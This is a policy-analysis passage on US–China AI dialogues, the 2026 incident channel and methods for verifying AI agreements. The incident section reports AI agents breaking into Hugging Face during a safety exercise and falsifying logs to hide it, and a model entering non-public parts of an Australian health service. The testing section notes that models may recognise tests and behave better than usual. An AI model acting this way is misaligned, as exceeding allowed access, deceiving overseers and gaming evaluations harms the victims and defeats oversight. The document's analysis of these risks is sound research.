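The nuclear statement is even harder to credit to these dialogues, because none of the five red lines concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials are more likely to have encountered the idea in a private series of talks on AI and national security. The commitment the United States made in 2022 is an even more likely source, because American officials were openly asking China to copy it.

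The best argument that the dialogues had influence is that two participants, Fu and Xue, were among the leading figures of an association that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. It was meant to act as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Western governments. Fu and Xue may have learned from the dialogues what such a body should do, but they had careers in Chinese policy long before Ditchley and might have set it up anyway. Velikhov's influence in the 1980s is easier to trace because he had direct access to Gorbachev.

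Whatever the cause, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Companies changed less, and only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year.

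### What Geneva lacked

Records from before the talks of 14 May 2024 are the best guide to which condition was missing, because they do not depend on how the talks went. They most clearly suggest a lack of perceived gains. Washington had offered only an exchange of views and had ruled out looser controls and joint research, which Beijing was thought to want. Each side also had little evidence of the other's good faith, because of the American chip controls and American worries about Chinese military AI.

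Chinese officials may also have been unaware of the dangers of rivalry over AI. Sullivan believes they saw runaway AI as an academic worry, and so had no reason to fear that rivalry would make it more likely, since China concentrated on applying AI across its economy while American companies pursued systems that could match humans at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were so ignorant of the risks. Both men were speaking two years later, so this condition is less certain than the other two.

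Much of the two governments' motivation was to hold talks rather than to change anything. Project Syndicate described them as paying "lip service" to dialogue because each wanted the rest of the world to see it taking part.

Six months after Geneva, the two presidents agreed on the nuclear statement in Peru, although the chip controls were still in force and neither side had given much new evidence of good faith. A lack of good faith therefore did not rule out every agreement on AI. But the danger was already familiar and the promise required almost nothing of either side, so this case does not show whether they agreed because they recognized the danger or because it was easy to act on.

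The change of US administration is a simpler and better explanation than the four conditions for the lack of AI talks in 2025, since Trump's government talked to Beijing about many other things. RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that Trump might suspend the dialogue if he won the election. His victory cannot explain why the Geneva meeting was disappointing, or why no second round was held in the eight months before he took office. With a different election result the dialogue might have continued, but the new officials would have had the same disagreement about chips.

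### Scores for 2023–2025

| Condition or outcome | Official talks | Unofficial talks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Weak to moderate, then weak in Washington | Strong | Officials wanted others to see them talking; the scientists came because they were worried |
| Awareness of costs | Probably weak in Beijing, moderate in Washington | Strong | Chinese officials reportedly found loss of control too abstract |
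| Evidence of good faith | Weak | Moderate | Chip controls overshadowed the talks; the scientists kept returning |
| Perceived gains | Weak in Beijing | Moderate | Washington excluded chips and joint research beforehand |
| Talks take place | Yes, once | Yes, four times | The presidents authorised the official round |
| Talks survive a shock | No | Yes | Only the scientists met in 2025 |
| Procedure works in use | None agreed | None agreed | The Venice proposals on emergencies stayed on paper |
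| State limits its conduct | Very little | No traceable effect | The nuclear statement required no visible change |
| Officials see the rival differently | No | Unknown | Scientists' statements reveal little about officials' views |

The scientists' talks survived better than the official ones partly because they needed less. The scientists' meeting in Shanghai, six months after Trump took office, required money, visas and a few dozen willing people. An official round requires both governments to want it at the same time, and in 2025 the American government showed no sign of wanting one.

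## The American–Chinese AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade negotiations in September 2026, more than two years after their single day of talks in Geneva. Within a week, their presidents had agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. The case is hard to assess because it is so recent. Most of the evidence is what officials chose to say in public, and there is no report yet of anyone using the channel.

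### From trade talks to an AI dialogue

When Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to set up a Board of Trade, a joint body that deals with tariffs and market access, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. The first AI talks after the visit did not come until 20 September, when the trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, met in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency, has three paragraphs on economics followed by one sentence on AI. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description excludes the Geneva talks, which were separate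 from the trade negotiations.

After AI moved to the trade talks, its negotiators were more senior than those in Geneva had been. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and his counterpart is a vice-premier.

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits whose next meeting was due by November (summarised in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry announced both the next day in an eight-point list of results, reported by Mint. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

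Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In ifeng's summary, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not respond to Bessent's specific plans.

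Nine days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### The November round

The governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. A short report from the Taiwanese outlet udn, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both had confirmed it for 27 November but named no source. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced a date. No report seems to have appeared by 4 December that the round took place or that either side had cancelled it.

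Officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting. They may also count their consultations in Shenzhen as the November round, since Bessent had said the summit there would advance the dialogue. But Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as due that month.

A week of silence after 27 November suggests that the round did not happen on that date, because Chinese media and officials had reported other recent talks quickly. Either government might, however, have asked to keep the round confidential. Bessent and He spoke by video on 6 November, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reported the call the next morning without saying what they discussed. The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its farm group met in Beijing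 on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry announced the farm talks the day after they ended. Chinese media had reported the AI exchange in September just as quickly.

### Two descriptions of one dialogue

The two governments issued separate accounts of what they had agreed.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
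| Topics | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Testing before release | On the agenda that Bessent expected | Not in the public summary |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI should remain under human control |

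AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people in almost every field. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it attached importance to the American position. This response avoided an argument with Trump without adopting his term, and Xi still called the technology AI in Shenzhen.

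The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 also let each government use its own words, but the two governments issued it together, so each knew what the other had declined to accept. The 2026 summaries are separate documents. When an item appears only in the American one, as testing before release does, China may have rejected it, left it out for brevity or never discussed it.

The difference in vocabulary could also cause trouble during an accident. According to EconoTimes, the White House used "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies that the arrangement covers, a term that might exclude older AI systems. If an ordinary trading program disrupted a stock exchange, Chinese officials might expect a warning under the agreement, while American officials might think no super intelligence incident had occurred.

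### How a warning would reach the other capital

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents each side must report, or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and appoint technical staff to do it. A warning would therefore depend on a company noticing the accident and admitting it to its own government.

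Experts have proposed different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger was unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country by an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

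The choice between the two rules would probably have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Triolo's rule would have required the United States to tell China about the attack, and Chan's probably would not have. In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Neither rule clearly covers that case, since the service was in a third country and there was no sign of serious harm.

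A warning is also more convincing if it comes early. Suppose Chinese officials discover that American agents have broken into a Chinese network, and think there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. If they ask, Washington might call it an accident in 90% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, so its denial should lower their estimate only to about 28%. A warning that arrives before they notice the intrusion is much better evidence, because an attacker who sent one would expose its own operation. If Washington would send an early warning in 50% of accidents and 5% of attacks, the estimate should fall to about 4%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the channel is useful mostly because it lets governments warn each other quickly.

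An early warning would have been impossible in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune in August 2026. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had at least four days to wonder who was attacking it before Washington could explain. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could mistake such a technical accident for an attack.

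### What the incidents contributed

VOA and the experts it interviewed linked these incidents to the dialogue, but no American or Chinese official seems to have publicly given either one as a reason for it. Bessent spoke more generally of guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incidents may still have pushed the two governments into talks, much as the Cuban crisis led Moscow to accept a standalone direct link.

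When Bessent did refer to actual harm, he used it to argue for competition. In a television interview on 20 November, he said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The timing is also inconclusive. The incidents came before the September talks, but interest in a dialogue began earlier still. In May, Geopolitechs was already asking whether Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, was restarting the conversation. The break-in at Hugging Face may have made officials more willing to set up a channel for accidents, and may explain why they chose that as their first project. Internal papers from August and September could settle this, but neither government has published any.

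Even an official who took the incidents very seriously might not have seen them as harm caused by hostility between the two countries. American AI agents attacked an American company, and the Australian service belonged to an ally. The obvious lesson was that OpenAI needed better safeguards, which it could develop without China's help. Rivalry makes such accidents worse because laboratories may rush and a victim may mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent's remark about misunderstanding refers to the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack. No official in either government seems to have publicly conceded that rivalry may make laboratories rush.

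### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, a result he called very important. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's word, since according to VOA no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists its subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts.

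Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to more than the ministry published, or Bessent may have mistaken a general phrase for a specific promise.

Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would affect a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, while the last would only require one person to approve an attack at the start, after which machines could choose every target. Centrum.cz also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

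The strict version requires much more trust than the loose one. The loose version, like the nuclear promise of 2024, has a trust threshold close to zero. Under the strict version, a side that waits for human approval could lose a battle to a rival whose machines act at once. If R is 3, T is 2 and P is 1, and this danger lowers S from 1 to −1, the threshold rises from zero to about 0.67. The presidents could therefore agree to the loose version without trusting each other, but it would change little about how either army fights.

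Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He welcomed the understanding but thought it needed defined limits, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation even if they formally made the decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

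### Chip rules three days before the summit

On 16 November, while Bessent was preparing to leave for China, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule further restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The rule covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, and tightens scrutiny of exports to several other countries. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

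Because Bessent's own department helped the Commerce Department write the rule, Chinese officials had good reason to treat it as the administration's settled policy rather than the work of a faction in Washington that disliked the talks. They may not have been surprised, since Bessent had said six days earlier that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He insisted afterwards that an agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The United States was fairly consistent in trying to warn China of accidents while denying it chips.

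An editorial in the Chinese-language edition of the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the dialogue but accused Washington of urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. It appeared on 12 November, before the new rule, which strengthened the accusation but is ambiguous evidence of American aims. American investigators were looking into suspected chip smuggling linked to Megaspeed International, and even a government with no wish to hold China back would have reason to close a gap that allowed smuggling. Caixin reported on 24 November that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and several other South-East Asian companies.

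American accusations that Chinese developers copy American models raise a similar problem. A developer can copy a model without stealing it, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. A company that did this would be seeking a cheap way to catch up, which is weak evidence of whether its government would give honest warning of an accident. But the suspicion makes it harder to compare testing methods, because an account of how a laboratory tests a model may reveal what the model can do. Chan thinks cooperation could begin with technical information that isn't sensitive.

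Beijing went ahead with meetings after the chip rule. Xi met Trump three days later, and naval officers from the two countries held safety talks in Shanghai that week. In 2022 and 2024, by contrast, China had suspended talks because of disputes over Taiwan. The contrast is mildly encouraging, but Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do. Xi was also hosting the APEC summit, and a quarrel with his most important guest would have spoiled it.

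China may also want American chips less than it did in Geneva. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was developing its own. He had an interest in making the controls look harmless, and there would have been little point in stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad if they no longer wanted them. Still, if he is even partly right, an offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments would now be worth less to Beijing.

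Relations remained uneven after Shenzhen. On 30 November American agencies warned companies of growing legal risks in doing business with China, and China's foreign ministry rejected the warning the next day, according to El Balad's *اتهامات لا أساس لها.. الصين ترد على تحذيرات أمريكية*. Also on 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in Washington that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". His statement is weak evidence of American intentions, because a government pursuing that policy would also have denied it.

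### What each government wanted

Both governments had practical reasons to keep relations calm in the autumn of 2026. They extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months. They were also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. China was to host the APEC summit in November and the United States the G20 summit in December, and in September each promised to support the other's event. Each president therefore needed the other to attend, a dependence that will last only until the G20 summit ends. Pruitt found this kind of positive dependence behind warmer contacts in the Middle East and South Africa.

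None of these gains comes from AI safety, but an AI dialogue inside the trade talks benefits from them, because a government that walked out would also put tariff cuts at risk. If the truce lapses, though, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. The farm group's busy schedule fits his view.

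Trump's statements on AI suggest he was willing to talk about accidents but not to limit development. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and he calls the technology "almost completely good". In Shenzhen he said "we have to watch it", and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules or a private understanding between the two leaders, and either would be consistent with rejecting global regulation.

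Beijing does want global rules. El Balad's *الصين* reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, and that states should not stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports that the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers support multilateral governance of military AI. China could gain a larger voice through such institutions, and arguments against barriers are useful to it because it is under chip controls.

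The incident channel avoids this dispute because it needs no global rules. It also gives each government something it values besides safety. Beijing gets recognition as the other leading AI power, and Washington gets talks without having to answer to the UN. A proposal to limit what developers may build would reopen the dispute at once.

### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that neither country has much reason to accept a serious limit, because the United States would risk its lead in AI and China, which is close enough to believe it can catch up, would give up its chance to overtake. The November chip rule and Bessent's emphasis on keeping the American lead are consistent with this view.

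Others reply that modest contact is worth having for its own sake. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Triolo believes the channel could remain useful when relations are tense if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

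McGuire said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, so he and his critics mostly differ over whether small agreements lead to larger ones. The 1963 hotline supports McGuire's view, since it was useful for decades but did not stop the arms race. The annual naval reviews under the 1972 agreement support the case for routine contact, because officers kept holding them through several periods of bad relations. But routine contact on the American–Chinese defence line did not ensure that anyone answered in a crisis.

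Unlike the military arrangements, which mainly protect American forces, the AI channel could benefit both countries. An AI agent that escapes in either country can reach networks in the other, and both governments may one day need to explain an accident. After the summer's incidents, Chinese officials might believe that American models are more likely than Chinese ones to cause trouble. If so, they have more reason to want a working AI channel than they had to want military channels at sea.

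Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that a notification system helps only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's proposal to compare testing practices would be a small start. Abiri expects American policy to be an obstacle, and Trump's views on regulation make that likely. Democrats won Congress in the November midterms, and some of them want much stricter rules, but Trump still conducts foreign policy.

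### Scores for 2026

| Condition or outcome | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | Moderate for talking, weak for limits | Both wanted stability, but neither offered to restrain development |
| Awareness of costs | Weak to moderate | Officials spoke of misunderstanding but did not cite the summer's incidents |
| Evidence of good faith | Weak | Talks were cheap, and the chip rule came three days before the summit |
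| Perceived gains | Moderate | The main gains were in trade and diplomacy |
| Talks take place | Yes | Officials held an AI round in September, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| Talks survive a shock | Too early to judge | The Shenzhen meeting followed the chip rule, but the November round is unconfirmed |
| Procedure works in use | Too early to judge | Neither government has announced a staff or a threshold |
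| State limits its conduct | No visible limit yet | The military understanding is unwritten and undefined |
| Officials see the rival differently | Little sign of it | Bessent warned against illusions about China |

The two governments agreed to more than they did in 2023–2025, although good faith is rated no higher. They could because an incident channel, like the 1963 hotline, exposes each side to little harm if the other misuses it. The larger difference from 2024 is that perceived gains are higher, because AI is now part of a set of negotiations that both presidents want to succeed.

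Trump will host the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and he expects to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May. The American government has cut down the summit's agenda, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that people familiar with the government's plans described the summit in July as a backdrop for the Trump–Xi meeting. By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced an AI item for the meeting. The presidents are due to discuss the tariff cuts and the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

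## Proposals for showing good faith in AI development

The American–Chinese talks of 2026 gave each government very little evidence of what the other was doing with AI. Bessent expects the two countries to compare testing practices, but a government can describe its tests honestly and still keep a dangerous model secret. Researchers have proposed getting stronger evidence from acts that reveal a government's intentions and from checks on its conduct, which can work even if its intentions are bad.

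### Four costly signals

In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. They differ in when the sender pays and whether its later conduct changes the price:

- Tying hands means making a promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a public commitment to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are payments that the sender makes at the start and cannot recover, such as the price of a large testing facility.
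- Instalment costs fall due later, such as the cost of running a system that accounts for the use of chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can earn some of them back. A developer might spend heavily on models whose workings people can interpret, then save money because such models are easier to check and repair.

Building an expensive testing facility is by itself little evidence of good faith, because a government that planned to use AI against its rivals would also want its systems to work properly and might build one too.

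In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) applied the four signals to a much harder problem, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not destroy them if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that sunk and instalment costs fail here because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready, so it would accept those costs at least as willingly. Public promises do little better, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Reducible costs are more promising. The United States could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but the deposit would have to be worth more to it than world domination.

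Officials also leave office, and people can change once they have power, so even a sincere signal is limited evidence of what a government will do in ten years. Patell and Guest still think the attempt is worth considering, because rivals don't know whether AI will ever let a state dominate the world and may need only modest reassurance. An ordinary safety agreement is an easier case, since a state would gain much less by skipping a promised test than by dominating the world.

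### Disclosing data centres and capabilities

A government could begin by telling its rival where its large data centres are, once its own companies had reported them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed adding usage reports and audits to the American reporting duties then in force, and eventually creating an international agency to monitor each country's system. The rival could check a list of sites, owners and chip numbers against satellite images, electricity records and chip sales.

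This comparison works well for big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure sites in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

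Sales records can help trace chips that images miss, but they also leave gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large sites covered buildings housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

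The list would tell a rival how much computing power a country has, but not what the country does with it. It is better evidence of good faith if it includes sites the rival had not found, since a government with something to hide would leave those out. The main secret at risk is the sites' locations, which an enemy could use for targeting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that Washington and Moscow nonetheless told each other where their nuclear bases were. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may not let anyone track the chips in military data centres.

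Capabilities are harder to disclose convincingly than large sites. Governments could exchange lists of sites now, but nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a list of models is complete. A company could report what its best unreleased model can do, but a rival could not discover an omitted model by trying the company's public products. A government might also understate a capability to avoid alarm, or overstate it to deter an attack. Even an honest report has a drawback, because competitors learn from it that the capability is possible.

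### Monitoring chips and their use

Inspectors would find it easiest to start at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could therefore record new AI chips before they ship. Chips already sold are harder to find. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

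The simplest way to confirm where chips are is to visit and count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists alternatives, including video tours that an auditor directs remotely and short-notice demands that an owner send back a chip.

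A state can also check a chip's location without a visit. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged the method feasible and relatively cheap. But Scher and Thiergart warn that if a cheat extracts the key, another computer can answer from wherever the chip is supposed to be.

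Companies already track some chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

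The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). His account is second-hand, but Nvidia's later announcement makes it easier to believe.

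*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that export enforcement could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. The engineering might be reusable in those agreements, but Beijing would have little reason to accept the results, because Nvidia's tool supports audits by the US Commerce Department, which restricts chip sales to China. Chinese regulators had also already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors.

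A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre logs its work and inspectors rerun samples of it. The inspectors then check whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose such a run needs 5 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and if inspectors confirm 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are far too few. But 20 such sites would together have 6 million unexplained chip-hours, which would be enough if the developer could split the run across all of them.

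The full record would contain the developer's most valuable secrets, including model weights, training data and code. To rerun the work safely, inspectors would need computers that both sides trust not to leak, and Baker and colleagues say that building these is still an unsolved problem. A less revealing option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run models that answer users' questions but the groups cannot exchange enough data to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and minor changes to existing technology, but no access to code.

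### Sharing and witnessing safety tests

Governments can share their AI testing with a rival by exchanging methods, sending results or letting the rival watch a test. Exchanging methods shows how a country looks for danger, but reveals nothing about any particular model. Results reveal more, but the sender could have tested a safer model or invented the numbers.

A witnessed test could use Confidential Computing, a chip feature that protects data even from the computer's owner. The two sides would first inspect and approve a testing program. The developer would then supply its encrypted model, and the foreign tester its encrypted questions. The chip would run the program and release only a short signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". The tester would not see the model's weights, and the developer could not train the model on the questions because they would be hidden from it. Britain's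 AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

The signature proves only that some model passed. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer uses the same model outside the test. A developer could remove safeguards after the test, which Patell and Guest note takes few resources for anyone who has the weights. The developer might also recognise the test and make the model behave better than usual. Anthropic and the British institute were not enemies. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology.

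Even a pass-or-fail result can reveal a secret. If a model fails a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the foreign tester learns that the developer has a model with that knowledge.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues combined these methods, and several that rely on people, into six layers. In principle, each layer could check a whole agreement on its own. To do so, it would have to establish that developers describe their work accurately, that the work follows the rules, that known data centres are not used for secret work, and that no large data centres are hidden. The scheme covers only work that takes thousands of chips and several months.

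| Layer | What it would provide | Main gap | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing | Partly, but probably breakable |
| Taps on networks | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that declared work adds up to total use | Analysis needs computers that both sides trust | No |
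| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Largely |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well | Largely |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Third parties cannot easily confirm it | Yes |

The layers that are ready depend on people, who may take a long time to talk. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the ban on biological weapons opened for signature. The technical layers could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The strictest form of AI audit would include surprise inspections and taking sample chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the audit's designers also said it was not yet feasible.

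### A lower trust threshold

In the earlier example, mutual cooperation was worth 3, exploiting the rival 2, mutual rivalry 1 and being exploited −3. With these payoffs, the trust threshold is 80%, meaning a state expects to gain from cooperating only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to cooperate too. A state that put the chance at 60% fell short of that threshold.

Now suppose that checks reveal cheating early enough for the victim to protect itself, so that being exploited is worth 0 instead of −3. The trust threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The same state now expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.6 from holding back, so it cooperates even though its confidence in its rival is still 60%. Without verification, it would have needed enough evidence of good faith to raise that confidence to 80%.

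Real checks would miss some cheating. If they catch half of it in time, the average payoff from being exploited is −1.5 and the threshold is about 0.71, which is still too high for this state. They would have to catch about 83% in time to lower the threshold to 0.6. Three independent layers that each catch half of all cheating would together catch 87.5%, which is just enough, but they would all fail together if they relied on the same compromised chip. A state that wanted to cheat would also choose the weakest point, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if hidden ones are easy to run.

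Checks can also make the rival more likely to cooperate. A government with bad intentions may keep an agreement because it expects to be caught breaking it, and the other side benefits whatever the reason.

Some people think the payoffs in AI are worse than in this example and put rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view but rejects it. In its illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races to build human-level AI and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, the checks would have to both protect the side that holds back and make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. If early detection cut the payoff from racing alone to 2.5 and raised the other side's payoff to 1.5, the threshold would be 0.5 again.

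All this depends on detecting violations in time. A government that detected a forbidden nuclear test in 1963 could respond by resuming its own testing, but a finished AI model is harder to undo. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett argues that a state could not prove it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would therefore need to discover a forbidden training run before it finished, and they would have a reasonable chance of doing so when runs last for months.

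### Efficient training, intentions and secrets

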